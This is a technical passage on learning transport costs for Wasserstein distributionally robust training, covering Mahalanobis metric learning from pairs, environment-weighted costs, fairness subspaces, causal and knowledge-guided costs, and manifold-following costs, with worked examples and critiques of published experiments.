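To see why, consider a single direction v. Let V_same be the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ over the similar pairs, and V_diff the same sum over the dissimilar pairs. The ratio

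vᵀV_same v / vᵀV_diff v

compares how much similar and dissimilar pairs differ along v. Every positive semidefinite Λ is a sum of terms w·vvᵀ, each with a weight w ≥ 0. Such a term adds w·vᵀV_same v to the quantity the trainer is minimising and w·vᵀV_diff v to the total that has to reach 1. Both are proportional to w, so the trainer can reach the total most cheaply by putting all the weight on the direction with the lowest ratio. Unless two directions tie for the lowest ratio, the solution is a single term w·vvᵀ. It has rank one, and it measures distance along v and ignores every other direction. A positive definite solution exists only if all directions have the same ratio.

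For example, suppose two similar pairs differ by (1, 0) and (0, 2), and two dissimilar pairs differ by (2, 0) and (0, 2). With Λ = diag(a, b), the problem is to minimise a + 4b subject to 4a + 4b ≥ 1. The solution is a = 0.25 and b = 0, so the adversary can move along the second axis at zero transport cost.

If a linear classifier's coefficient vector β has any component along a direction with zero transport cost, the adversary can raise the loss without limit by moving points along that direction. The trainer must therefore choose β as a multiple of v. In effect, the metric-learning step fixes the direction of β, and robust training determines only its length.

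That classifier may be Fisher's discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. The direction with the lowest ratio is the leading eigenvector of V_same⁻¹V_diff. *Distance Metric Learning VS. Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (Alipanahi, Biggs and Ghodsi, 2008) shows that this is also Fisher's direction when the two classes are the same size and every pair is used. Blanchet and colleagues count only near neighbours as similar pairs, so their direction would usually be somewhat different.

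Blanchet and colleagues attribute the pair problem to Xing and colleagues (2002), whose constraint differed in requiring the unsquared distances between dissimilar pairs to add up to at least 1. According to Alipanahi and colleagues, Xing and colleagues chose this form because squaring the distances always gives a rank-one matrix. Ying and Li (2012) report in *Distance Metric Learning with Eigenvalue Optimization* that the 2002 paper itself contains this warning.

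For the four pairs, the original constraint is 2√a + 2√b ≥ 1. The square root rises steeply near zero, so even a small weight on the second axis helps satisfy the constraint, and the solution is a = 0.16 and b = 0.01. Multiplying diag(0.16, 0.01) by 25 gives the matrix diag(4, 0.25) from the worked example. Using the plain distance prevents the collapse here, but it does not guarantee a positive definite matrix for every set of pairs.

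Ying and Li propose another criterion, which maximises the smallest squared distance among dissimilar pairs while limiting the sum over similar pairs. If we restrict Λ to diagonal matrices, the three criteria give the following results for the same four pairs.

| What the fit makes large for dissimilar pairs | Λ | Squared cost of a step along the first axis, relative to the second |
|---|---|---|
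| Sum of squared distances | diag(0.25, 0) | infinite |
| Sum of plain distances | diag(0.16, 0.01) | 16 |
| Smallest squared distance | diag(0.2, 0.2) | 1 |

The transport cost of moving along the second axis is zero under the first criterion, low under the second, and at least as high as that of moving along the first axis under the third. A trainer who learns the cost from labelled pairs therefore still has to choose the criterion by hand, and that choice substantially affects the result.

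It is unclear which kind of matrix the 2017 experiments used. Blanchet and colleagues cite Xing and colleagues' algorithm as a way to solve their squared problem, and their follow-up paper uses it directly. If they ran the algorithm unchanged, it imposed the constraint on unsquared distances and could have returned a matrix of higher rank.

The squared criterion is faster to optimize, however. On a set of 47 soybean plants with 35 measurements each, Alipanahi and colleagues needed about 0.01 seconds for their eigenvector methods and 280 seconds for the algorithm of Xing and colleagues. Their methods avoid a rank-one solution by finding several mutually orthogonal directions at once. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Λ is simpler and gives every direction a positive cost. But the size of that multiple then sets the cost of every direction to which the fit gave zero cost, and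 the labelled pairs don't determine it.

### Directions in which no pair differs

The pair method has a more basic difficulty for keeping the adversary near the data manifold. Both members of every pair are real examples. If the data lie exactly on a flat surface, no two examples differ in the normal direction, so the weight Λ puts on that direction affects neither the sum over similar pairs nor the sum over dissimilar ones. Any weight is then optimal, including zero, so the pairs provide no information about what the transport cost of leaving the surface should be.

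Real data usually vary a little in such directions, and the result then depends on which constraint is used. If we shrink the second axis in the four-pair example by a factor of ten, two of the pairs differ by (0, 0.2) instead of (0, 2). Under the squared constraint, moving along the second axis still has zero cost. Under the plain-distance constraint, the axis's weight rises from 0.01 to 1, and a step along it now has about six times the squared cost of an equal step along the first axis. Standardising the inputs beforehand makes no difference, because the fitted weights change to compensate. The original form of the problem, with the plain-distance constraint, therefore gives thin directions a high cost, as someone training with on-manifold perturbations would want, while the published form, with the squared constraint, can give them zero cost.

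Both fail when the manifold is curved. Alipanahi and colleagues point out that using a Mahalanobis metric is equivalent to applying one linear map to all the data and then measuring Euclidean distance. Such a map can stretch a circle into an ellipse but cannot unroll it. A vertical step is tangent to the unit circle at (1, 0) and normal to it at (0, 1), but a single Λ gives the step the same cost at both points. For any Λ, short tangential and normal steps of equal length have the same average squared cost around the circle.

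Blanchet and colleagues included a variant that can bend. It first transforms the inputs with a function Φ and then measures distance between the results:

c(x, x′) = (Φ(x) − Φ(x′))ᵀΛ(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)).

Φ must be continuous and map different inputs to different points, so that moving between two different inputs always has a nonzero transport cost. In the experiments, Φ consisted of the inputs and their quadratic terms.

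Quadratic terms suit the circle because x₁² + x₂² equals 1 everywhere on it. If the cost is the ordinary squared distance plus 100 times the squared change in x₁² + x₂², a tangential step of 0.1 from (1, 0) has a cost of 0.02, and an outward normal step of the same length has a cost of 4.42. These costs are the same at every other point of the circle. A jump across the gap in the circle would still have a cost of only 0.04, because x₁² + x₂² is 1 at both ends of the jump.

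The pairs do not determine the weight on x₁² + x₂², here 100, either, because that quantity is the same for every example on the circle. The transformed metric can express a cost that follows the manifold, but fitting it requires some information about inputs off the manifold, or at least some noise in the data.

Another way to follow a curve is to let the matrix vary with the starting point x. In 2018, Blanchet and colleagues analysed transport costs of this kind, with the form (x − x′)ᵀA(x)(x − x′). Their example was a portfolio in which market expectations of volatility made the transport cost of perturbing some returns lower than others. They left fitting A(x) for classifiers to other work.

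### Tests on small samples

Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on six two-class problems from the UCI collection. Five of them concern breast cancer, the biodegradation of chemicals (QSAR), telescope readings (MAGIC), particle identification (MiniBooNE) and spam email (Spambase). The sixth appears in the paper only as BN. For each problem they drew 200 random splits into training and test data, and they trained on only 20 to 150 examples. According to the 2019 version of the paper, they used so few examples because they wanted the training distribution Pₙ to differ noticeably from the distribution behind it, which is when robust training should help.

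The main comparison was with L1-regularised logistic regression, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The table gives averages over the splits.

| Data set (training examples) | Test log-loss: L1 | Learned Λ | Learned Λ with quadratic terms | Accuracy: L1 | Learned Λ | Learned Λ with quadratic terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (40) | 0.428 | 0.126 | 0.119 | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.955 |
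| BN (20) | 0.340 | 0.275 | 0.194 | 0.930 | 0.919 | 0.931 |
| QSAR (80) | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.646 | 0.733 | 0.736 |
| MAGIC (30) | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.576 | 0.665 | 0.727 | 0.730 |
| MiniBooNE (30) | 0.910 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.716 |
| Spambase (150) | 0.588 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.811 | 0.887 | 0.889 |

The learned cost lowered test log-loss on all six problems. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points on four of them and fell slightly on the other two, BN and MiniBooNE. The quadratic terms helped substantially only on BN.

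Log-loss can be high even when most predictions are correct, because it penalizes confident mistakes severely. The most extreme example is ordinary logistic regression on the breast-cancer data, which fitted the 40 training examples with zero loss but had a test loss of 8.75, despite classifying 76% of the test examples correctly. Any method that keeps the weights from growing too large will have a much lower test loss.

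The L1 baseline also looks weak. A classifier that always assigns probability one half to both classes has a log-loss of 0.693, and L1 regression did worse than that on QSAR and MiniBooNE. A strong enough L1 penalty sets every weight to zero and produces this same classifier, so L1 regression with a well-chosen penalty should seldom do much worse. On QSAR, L1 regression was also less accurate than regression with no penalty (0.646 against 0.701). Perhaps there were too few examples for cross-validation to select a good penalty, or the range of penalties was too narrow.

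A more important gap is the lack of a run with Λ set to the identity matrix, which would have used the same robust method with a cost based on ordinary distance. Without it, we can't separate the benefit of learning the cost from the benefit of replacing an L1 penalty with a Euclidean kind of robustness. Blanchet and colleagues also measured performance only on unaltered test examples, so the experiments don't show how the method handles attacks. They found that the complete method predicts better than a poorly performing L1 baseline when training data are scarce.

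### Fitting the metric to the worst pairs

A matrix estimated from 20 or 30 examples varies a good deal from sample to sample. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that this makes the test error more variable, and add a second layer of robustness to counter it. They assume that some of the pairs are wrong, without knowing which, and fit Λ to the worst subset.

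In each round, the trainer selects the share α of similar pairs that are furthest apart under the current Λ and the same share of dissimilar pairs that are closest together. It updates Λ using only these pairs and reselects them every five or ten steps. With α = 100%, this is the original method. The paper describes α in one place as the share of constraints that hold and in another as the share of pairs that are wrong. In the experiments, a lower α means more suspected noise, which fits the first description.

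The method discards the pairs that already fit well, which is different from detecting and removing mistakes. If two examples of different kinds enter the similar set by error, they will probably be far apart, and the method will keep them. This protects the trainer if the easy pairs turn out to be the misleading ones, but it also gives more influence to the pairs that look most suspicious.

Blanchet and colleagues used the same six problems, again with 200 splits. The following test log-losses include standard deviations over the splits.

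| Data set | L1 | All pairs | Worst 90% of pairs | Worst 50% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.428 | 0.126 ± 0.034 | 0.126 ± 0.023 | 0.132 ± 0.015 |
| BN | 0.340 | 0.275 ± 0.093 | 0.259 ± 0.086 | 0.288 ± 0.059 |
| QSAR | 0.755 | 0.557 ± 0.023 | 0.554 ± 0.019 | 0.579 ± 0.017 |
| MAGIC | 0.610 | 0.571 ± 0.043 | 0.561 ± 0.035 | 0.590 ± 0.029 |
| MiniBooNE | 0.910 | 0.613 ± 0.053 | 0.609 ± 0.044 | 0.623 ± 0.029 |
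| Spambase | 0.588 | 0.333 ± 0.023 | 0.331 ± 0.018 | 0.337 ± 0.013 |

At α = 90%, the spread fell on every problem and the average loss fell or stayed the same. The one doubtful case is Spambase, where the earlier paper had already reported a standard deviation of 0.018 for the original method. Blanchet and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted Λ to triplets of examples, in which the first should be closer to the second than to the third. Average loss fell by at most 0.03 in either version, so the main benefit is the smaller spread. Accuracy still fell on BN and MiniBooNE when they fitted Λ to pairs.

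At α = 50% the spread fell further, but on all six problems the average loss was higher than with all pairs. Blanchet and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards L1 regression, with less benefit from the learned cost. The four-pair example suggests why the learned directions matter less. With α = 50%, only the closer of the two dissimilar pairs counts towards the constraint, so a and b must both be at least 0.25, and moving along the second axis can no longer have zero cost. Ordinary distance, with a = b = 0.25, is one of the solutions.

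If that is the mechanism, the drift is towards ordinary distance, and it is towards L1 regression only in that ordinary distance and L1 regression both ignore the information in the pairs. The results fit this explanation better than a drift towards L1 regression itself. The loss moved about halfway back to the L1 result on MAGIC, but a fifth of the way or less on the other five problems, and under 2% on Spambase. Most of the advantage over L1 regression therefore remained after a change that should have weakened the learned cost. Much of that advantage may not have depended on the learned directions, and the missing run with Λ equal to the identity would show whether it did.

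## Learning the cost from environments, sensitive attributes and earlier models

Labelled pairs show which differences between inputs accompany a difference in label, but only in the data at hand. If most of the water birds in a set of photographs appear over water, the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does, and the labelled pairs give no basis for fitting a metric that treats the two differently. A trainer who suspects that the background will change needs additional information. Four methods published between 2019 and 2025 each use a different kind to set the transport cost.

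| Extra information | Moves with a low cost | Moves with a higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data from several environments | Changes to inputs whose link with the label varies | Changes to inputs whose link with the label is stable |
| A sensitive attribute, or groups of comparable examples | Changes along directions tied to the attribute | All other changes |
| A causal model | Changes to a sensitive attribute together with their effects | Changes that break the causal relations |
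| Coefficients of an earlier model | Changes that leave the earlier model's predictions alone | Changes that alter those predictions |

### Weights from several environments

*Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the input variables, or covariates, fall into two groups. The stable covariates S, such as the shape of the bird, have the same relation to the label everywhere. The unstable covariates V, such as the background, don't change the expected label once S is known: E[Y | S, V] = E[Y | S]. The trainer doesn't know which covariates are stable, but has data from at least two environments, meaning data sets collected under different conditions.

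Stable Adversarial Learning (SAL) gives each covariate k a weight wₖ and uses the cost

c_w(x, x′) = Σₖ wₖ²(xₖ − x′ₖ)².

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal matrix. A weight of 10 makes a step along that covariate 100 times as expensive as a weight of 1. Training alternates between two updates:

1. With the weights fixed, the trainer applies the fixed-penalty method of Sinha and colleagues with this cost: gradient ascent on the inputs, then a descent step on the classifier's parameters θ.
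2. The trainer measures the loss on the original data in each environment and computes R, the average of these losses plus α times the difference between the largest and the smallest. A gradient step on w then lowers R.

The weights affect R only indirectly. Raising wₖ shortens the adversary's moves along covariate k, which changes the inputs the classifier trains on, which changes θ and therefore the losses. SAL multiplies the derivatives of these three links,

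∂R/∂w = ∂R/∂θ · ∂θ/∂X_A · ∂X_A/∂w,

where X_A stands for the moved inputs. It accumulates approximations to the last two factors during the descent and ascent steps. The published approximation to ∂X_A/∂w lacks a factor of 2wₖ, apparently because it overlooks that the cost squares the weights. The sign is still right, but the formula understates the effect of changing a weight that is already large.

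After each update, SAL projects the weights back onto the set where the smallest weight is 1.

### Why the scale of the cost has to be fixed

Learning the cost and the classifier together requires some rule of this kind, because raising all the costs is equivalent to cutting the budget. In the linear regression of the previous section, the worst-case root-mean-square error is the ordinary one plus √δ · √(Σₖ βₖ²/wₖ²). With β = (1, 1) and δ = 0.04, the second term takes these values:

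| Weights | Added to the error by the adversary |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.283 |
| (1, 10) | 0.201 |
| (10, 10) | 0.028 |
| (1000, 1000) | 0.0003 |

If the trainer chose w to minimise the worst-case error, the weights would grow without limit. The adversary could then no longer perturb the data, and training would reduce to ordinary regression.

SAL's rule excludes the last two rows, but it would not be enough by itself. Suppose we add a third covariate that is pure noise, with a coefficient of zero. The weights (1000, 1000, 1) satisfy the rule, yet the only covariate the adversary can move at low transport cost has no effect on the prediction. SAL therefore needs a separate criterion for choosing the weights, so it uses R instead of the worst-case loss.

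Even R needs a positive α to be useful for learning the cost. Ordinary training already aims for a low average loss on the training data, so with α = 0 a powerless adversary would usually give close to the lowest possible R. A positive α penalizes the gap between environments, which gives the trainer a reason to keep the cost of perturbing unstable covariates low.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, for the same budget, their uncertainty set is smaller than the one for ordinary distance. The normalisation keeps every weight at 1 or above, so no move has a lower transport cost than under ordinary distance, and the adversary can reach no new distributions. The proof would apply equally to weights that made the background hard to perturb and the bird easy to perturb, so only experiments can show whether SAL finds the right weights.

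### Tests on shifted data

In the simplest experiment, S determines the label through Y = 5S + S² + noise, and V = aY + noise. The training data contain 180 examples with a = 1 and 20 with a = −0.1, and the test environments range from a = −2 to a = 2. Ordinary linear regression relied heavily on V and failed when a changed. As the budget grew, Wasserstein DRO with ordinary distance shrank the coefficients of both S and V, which made its error steadier across environments but higher on average than ordinary regression's. SAL reduced the coefficient of V, left the coefficient of S almost unchanged, and had the lowest and steadiest error.

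Liu and colleagues then made V an effect of the label, with more noise in each successive environment. They trained on the first three environments and tested on seven more. They also tried invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which adds a penalty when rescaling the output would improve the classifier in any one environment. The table gives the prediction error in the first and last environments.

| Method | Five stable, five unstable covariates: first | Last | Nine stable, one unstable: first | Last |
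|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.281 | 0.824 | 0.272 | 0.580 |
| Wasserstein DRO, ordinary distance | 0.282 | 1.165 | 0.300 | 0.596 |
| IRM | 0.287 | 0.504 | 0.306 | 0.394 |
| SAL | 0.324 | 0.458 | 0.290 | 0.294 |

They attribute the poor result of ordinary-distance DRO to excessive pessimism, but pessimism alone doesn't easily explain why its error quadrupled as V became less informative. A more likely reason is that a penalty on the length of β favours covariates that predict a lot per unit of coefficient, as five noisy copies of the label do. Robust training may then have increased the model's reliance on V. This would fit with the result for only one unstable covariate, where ordinary-distance DRO did about as badly as ordinary training.

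SAL beat IRM by less when the shift came from biased selection of examples (an average error of 0.449 against 0.464 in a typical setting). On house prices from King County in the United States, the researchers trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on houses from later decades. SAL had the lowest average error and the smallest spread, but it did slightly worse than IRM and ordinary-distance DRO on houses from the training decades.

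The hardest test used MNIST digits coloured red or green. Colour predicted the label in most training images and the opposite label in the test images. Test accuracy was 8.5% for ordinary training, 48% for ordinary-distance DRO, 51% for IRM and 57% for SAL. Guessing would score 50%, and reading every digit correctly would score about 80%, because the researchers had randomly flipped 20% of the labels. SAL assumes that each feature is either stable or unstable, which suits tables of named variables better than images. Its weights here applied to 128 features extracted by a neural network, and any feature that mixes colour with shape is neither stable nor unstable.

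### Making sensitive changes free

A correspondence study tests for discrimination by changing the names on résumés and comparing the responses. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) base a transport cost on the same idea in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. Their goal is individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat comparable people alike, and they use a fair metric to define who is comparable.

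The metric depends on a sensitive subspace, a set of directions tied to an attribute such as race or gender. If P is the matrix that projects onto this subspace, the cost is

c(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ(I − P)(x − x′).

The part of a move inside the sensitive subspace has zero cost, and the rest has its ordinary squared cost. If the horizontal direction is the only sensitive one, the move (3, 0.1) has a cost of 0.01 instead of 9.01.

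If the attribute is recorded for some people, the trainer can estimate the sensitive subspace by fitting a logistic or softmax regression that predicts the attribute from the inputs. The regression's coefficient vectors span this subspace. The trainer needs the attribute only for this step, not for training or using the final classifier.

If the sensitive attribute is not recorded, the trainer supplies groups of examples that should be treated as comparable. Subtracting each group's mean removes what its members share, and the directions in which they still differ most are treated as sensitive. For example, a group at (3, 1), (5, 1) and (7, 1) becomes (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the horizontal direction is sensitive. This works under a factor model in which each input is Au + Bv plus noise, where u contains the sensitive attributes and v the relevant ones. Members of a comparable group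 have nearly the same v, so subtracting the mean removes Bv, and factor analysis can then find the directions in A.

Both procedures finish before the classifier's training begins, and I − P multiplies every squared length by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on direction, so training cannot raise the costs.

For each batch of examples, the training algorithm, SenSR, does the following:

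1. It moves each input to a point where the loss minus λ times the cost is as high as possible.
2. It replaces λ by max{0, λ − s(δ − average cost of the moves)}, where s is a step size. The price rises if the batch has exceeded the budget and falls if some of the budget is left.
3. It updates the classifier at the moved inputs.

Unlike the fixed-penalty method, SenSR thus keeps to a prescribed budget, δ, but this budget does not limit moves that have zero cost. A linear classifier therefore has to ignore zero-cost directions, as in the previous section. With neural networks, the published code first takes a set number of steps inside the sensitive subspace and then further steps in all directions. The number and size of those first steps act as a second budget. Yurochkin and colleagues report that steps that are too small can leave the unfairness in place, while large ones do not seem to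 do harm.

One test of SenSR used a classifier that labels words as positive or negative from their embeddings, which are lists of 300 numbers. People's names should all get the same score, so SenSR treated about 11,000 baby names from New York City as one comparable group and kept the 50 directions along which their embeddings vary most. The table gives the difference in average score between typically white and typically African-American names, between male and female names, and between two sentences that suggest getting Italian or Mexican food.

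| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Food gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust, with ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Ordinary, after removing the sensitive directions | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, subspace from baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, subspace from the test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

The second row uses robust training without the learned cost, a comparison that Blanchet and colleagues' tests lacked. Its race gap is 13 times that of SenSR with the baby names, so the choice of cost clearly mattered here. Simply deleting the sensitive directions achieved part of the improvement. When the researchers built the subspace from the 94 names in the test, the gaps for names shrank further but the food gap grew to 1.11, which shows that a metric can overfit the examples that define it.

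The other test used Adult, a data set for predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The sensitive subspace contained the columns for gender and race and the direction that best predicted gender from the other columns. SenSR lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income classes, from 82.9% to 78.9%. With SenSR, switching "husband" and "wife" left the prediction unchanged for 93.4% of people, compared with 84.8% after ordinary training and 86.8% after deleting the sensitive directions. Neither "husband" nor "wife" was one of the chosen directions, so the fairness extended somewhat beyond the changes the researchers had specified.

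### Letting a change carry its consequences

Changing only the gender column leaves a person's education and income as they were, even if gender affected both. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, include such effects in the cost. A structural causal model computes each variable from its causes and an independent noise term. In their example,

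education = gender + U_E,

income = gender + 2 · education + U_I,

where gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. A man with education 1 and income 1 has noise terms U_E = 0 and U_I = −2. With the same noise terms, a woman would have education 0 and income −2. She is his counterfactual twin.

The trainer calculates the cost of a move as the distance between the noise terms before and after it, ignoring the sensitive attribute. The table compares this causal distance with the sum of the absolute changes in education and income.

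| Change to the man with education 1 and income 1 | Ordinary distance | Causal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Education rises by 0.05 and income follows | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Education rises by 0.05 and income stays the same | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gender changes and the other variables follow | 4 | 0 |
| Gender changes and the other variables stay the same | 0 | 2 |

The causal distance reverses the order within each pair. A change that follows the equations costs less than one that breaks them.

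For a linear classifier, the effect on training is easy to see. If the score is β_G · gender + β_E · education + β_I · income, substituting the equations gives

(β_G + β_E + 3β_I) · gender + (β_E + 2β_I) · U_E + β_I · U_I.

The adversary can replace a person with their twin at zero transport cost, so the worst-case loss contains the larger of the two losses for each person. For logistic loss and a cost equal to the plain Euclidean distance between noise terms, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the only other term is δ times the length of the vector (β_E + 2β_I, β_I). The penalty on education therefore includes its effect through income.

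Deleting the gender column doesn't make the classifier fair in this sense, as the first bracket also shows. A score equal to education plus income still differs by 4 between twins. The classifier can remove that difference only by using gender with a coefficient of −4.

This method needs the most prior knowledge of the four, because someone has to supply the causal graph before the trainer can fit its equations to data. The fit also sets the scale of the cost, since each noise term enters its equation with a coefficient of 1 and so has the same units as the variable. The classifier's loss isn't used to fit the equations.

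Ehyaei and colleagues took published graphs for Adult and for COMPAS, a set of records of criminal defendants, and fitted linear equations. They also generated data from a linear model of their own. They measured unfairness as the share of people for whom some input within a causal distance of 0.05 gets a different prediction.

| Data | Accuracy: ordinary training | Causal cost | Unfair share: ordinary training | Causal cost |
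|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 79% | 73% | 5% | 4% |
| COMPAS | 68% | 66% | 26% | 5% |
| Generated | 69% | 66% | 40% | 4% |

Unfairness falls sharply on COMPAS and the generated data, with little loss of accuracy, but the result on Adult is poor. According to Yurochkin and colleagues, a quarter of the people in Adult earn at least $50,000. If the proportion was the same in this experiment, a classifier that always predicted the lower income would have been 75% accurate and perfectly fair. The measure of unfairness also uses the same causal distance as the training cost, so an error in the graph would distort both, and the test could not detect it.

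### Protecting an earlier model's predictions

A hospital with few patients of its own may have access to a model fitted to a much larger population. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the coefficients b of an earlier linear model to define the cost of a move Δ:

c(x, x + Δ) = ‖Δ‖² + τ(bᵀΔ)².

Here bᵀΔ is the resulting change in the earlier model's prediction, and τ expresses how much the trainer trusts that model. The cost is a squared Mahalanobis distance with Λ = I + τbbᵀ, so for linear regression the penalty is again √δ · √(βᵀΛ⁻¹β). Inverting Λ gives

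βᵀΛ⁻¹β = ‖β‖² − (bᵀβ)²/(‖b‖² + 1/τ).

If τ is infinite, the adversary can make only moves with bᵀΔ = 0. Write the new coefficients as β = κb + r, where r is at right angles to b. For any permitted move, βᵀΔ = rᵀΔ, so the previous section's argument for linear regression applies with r in place of β. The root-mean-square error can rise by at most √δ‖r‖, and the adversary can reach this bound because moves along r are permitted. Since ‖r‖ is the distance from β to the line through b, the worst-case error is

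RMSE(β) + √δ · min over κ of ‖β − κb‖.

For b = (2, 1) and β = (1, 1), the penalty per unit of √δ depends on τ as follows.

| Trust τ | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary distance) | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| Infinite | 0.45 |

With infinite trust, β = (4, 2) and β = (−2, −1) have no penalty. The method pulls the new model towards the line through b, and the new data determine the scale and sign. With ordinary distance, a very large budget would shrink β to zero, but here the trainer still has to fit one number, κ.

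A linear model must ignore sensitive directions, but it can put any weight, without penalty, on a direction with infinite transport cost.

The first term of the cost, ‖Δ‖², has a fixed coefficient, which prevents the trainer from scaling up all the costs. But the penalty never increases as τ rises, so a trainer who chose τ to minimise the worst-case loss would always choose infinite trust in the earlier model, however bad it was. Wang and colleagues choose τ on separate validation data instead. They also point out that if the coefficient vectors of several earlier models span the whole input space and τ is infinite, the adversary can only choose Δ = 0, and robust training becomes ordinary fitting.

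All the tests were simulations. Results were averaged over 100 runs, and the earlier model was fitted to 800 examples. In regression with 100 covariates and 50 new examples, when the correlation between the old and new true coefficients was 0.3, the method explained 59% of the variance in new data. Trans-Ridge, an existing transfer method, explained 39%, and ordinary-distance DRO without the earlier model explained 11%. At a correlation of 0.95, both transfer methods explained about 91%. Using finite instead of infinite τ changed these results by at most 0.3 percentage points.

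The classification results are less favourable. With 80 new examples, ordinary-distance DRO was 65.4% accurate, while Wang and colleagues' method reached only 58.3% at a correlation of 0.3 and 64.6% at 0.5. Their method did better only at correlations of 0.7 and above, although they state that free choice of sign and scale can prevent negative transfer, where an earlier model makes the new one worse. The classification test used infinite τ, which cannot reproduce the ordinary penalty for any budget. A small finite τ could have approximated that penalty, so allowing finite τ might have helped here, even though it made no difference in regression.

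### Cheap moves that leave the data

None of these costs measures how likely an input is. In SAL's simplest experiment, most training examples lie near the curve V = 5S + S². Moving along this curve from S = 1 to S = 1.1 raises V from 6 to 6.71. If the learned weights are 10 for S and 1 for V, this move has a transport cost of 1.50. Raising V by the same 0.71 without changing S moves the point off the curve but has a transport cost of only 0.50.

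A cost that followed the manifold would reverse this order and defeat the purpose of SAL. If S and V always moved together, a prediction based on S alone and one based on V alone would change by nearly the same amount, so training would not favor S over V. To make the classifier less dependent on V, the adversary has to produce combinations of S and V that rarely occur in the training data.

The earlier model's coefficients don't describe where inputs lie. If the data varied only along b, an infinite τ would forbid every move along the data and allow only moves away from it. A causal model does describe how variables occur together, but its cost depends on how far a noise term moves, not on where it ends up. Raising U_E from 0 to 1 has the same cost as raising it from 3 to 4, even though the density at 4 is about 1,800 times lower than at 1 if U_E is standard normal, as in the education example.

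A fairness cost may deliberately let the adversary move examples away from the data. Yurochkin and colleagues illustrate this with a large and a small group of examples separated horizontally, and make horizontal moves free. Geodesic distance was supposed to stop the adversary from crossing empty space on the circle with a gap, but here the adversary is meant to cross it. They note that moved examples can land where there are no data, which can reveal unfair treatment that the data alone would not show. The "husband" and "wife" test also does this by creating records of men listed as wives. If a minority has few members in the data, a cost that penalised rare inputs would discourage the adversary from testing how the classifier treats them.

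## Costs that follow the local directions of the manifold

A single matrix Λ cannot follow a curved manifold. The cost that Blanchet and colleagues analysed in 2018 is more flexible, because its positive definite matrix A(x) depends on the starting point x:

c(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀA(x)(x − x′).

On the unit circle, x points in the normal direction, so A(x) = I + 99xxᵀ makes the squared cost of a normal step 100 times that of a tangential step of the same length.

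### A separate matrix for each example

Blanchet and colleagues studied affine decision rules, whose loss depends on the input only through a linear score βᵀx, possibly plus a constant. To change the score by s at the lowest transport cost, the adversary should move along A(x)⁻¹β, which costs s²/(βᵀA(x)⁻¹β). For each example, it therefore only has to choose how far to move.

A single matrix Λ doesn't affect how a small budget is split among a linear classifier's examples, but a matrix A(x) that varies with x does. Example i's share is proportional to aᵢ² · βᵀA(xᵢ)⁻¹β, where aᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score at that example. Suppose the score on the circle is the height, so β = (0, 1). Then βᵀA(x)⁻¹β is 1 at (1, 0), where the height changes along the data, and 0.01 at (0, 1), where a short step can change the height only by leaving the circle. If the two examples have the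 same slope aᵢ, the first gets 100 times as much of the budget as the second.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β and a budget below a threshold, the worst-case distribution is unique. As the budget grows, each example moves further along its own straight line, except examples where the loss is flat, which do not move. They illustrate this with logistic regression on 64 points in the plane. They hold the decision boundary fixed, and the two classes move in opposite directions until more than half of the points are on the wrong side.

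They also prove that, for small budgets, the dual objective is strongly convex in β and a rescaled λ together, on a region that contains the solution. A strongly convex function curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has a single minimum and gradient descent finds it faster. The guaranteed curvature is proportional to √δ. They give linear regression with fewer examples than coefficients as a problem that isn't strongly convex without the adversary. The theorem needs a smooth, convex loss and a cost per unit step that stays between fixed positive bounds at every x, so it doesn't cover a cost that forbids moves normal to the manifold.

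None of these results involves a manifold. The classification experiments used A(x) = I, and the portfolio test used the matrix (V̄/Vᵢ)I for month i, where Vᵢ is that month's option-implied volatility and V̄ is the average. This matrix gave better combinations of return and risk than a constant one over 100 random selections of 20 S&P 500 stocks, tested on 2000 to 2017. However, a multiple of the identity changes only how far each example moves, not its direction.

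### One long step or many short ones

With the cost matrix A(x) = I + 99xxᵀ, moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) has a cost of 1, although (1, 1) is 0.41 off the circle. Moving a distance of 1 along the circle instead ends at (0.54, 0.84) and has a cost of 21.8, because the matrix at (1, 0) puts a large weight on horizontal movement, which is perpendicular to the circle at that point. The squared geodesic cost of the same move is only 1. For long moves, a cost that uses only the matrix at the starting point can therefore be lower for inputs off the manifold than for inputs on it.

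The adversary can avoid this by taking short steps and recomputing the tangent direction after each. On the circle, each step is perpendicular to the radius, so a step of length h adds h² to the squared distance from the centre. After ten steps of 0.1, the distance from the centre is √1.1, or about 1.05.

| Steps, each with a fresh tangent | Length of each step | Final distance from the circle |
|---|---|---|
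| 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

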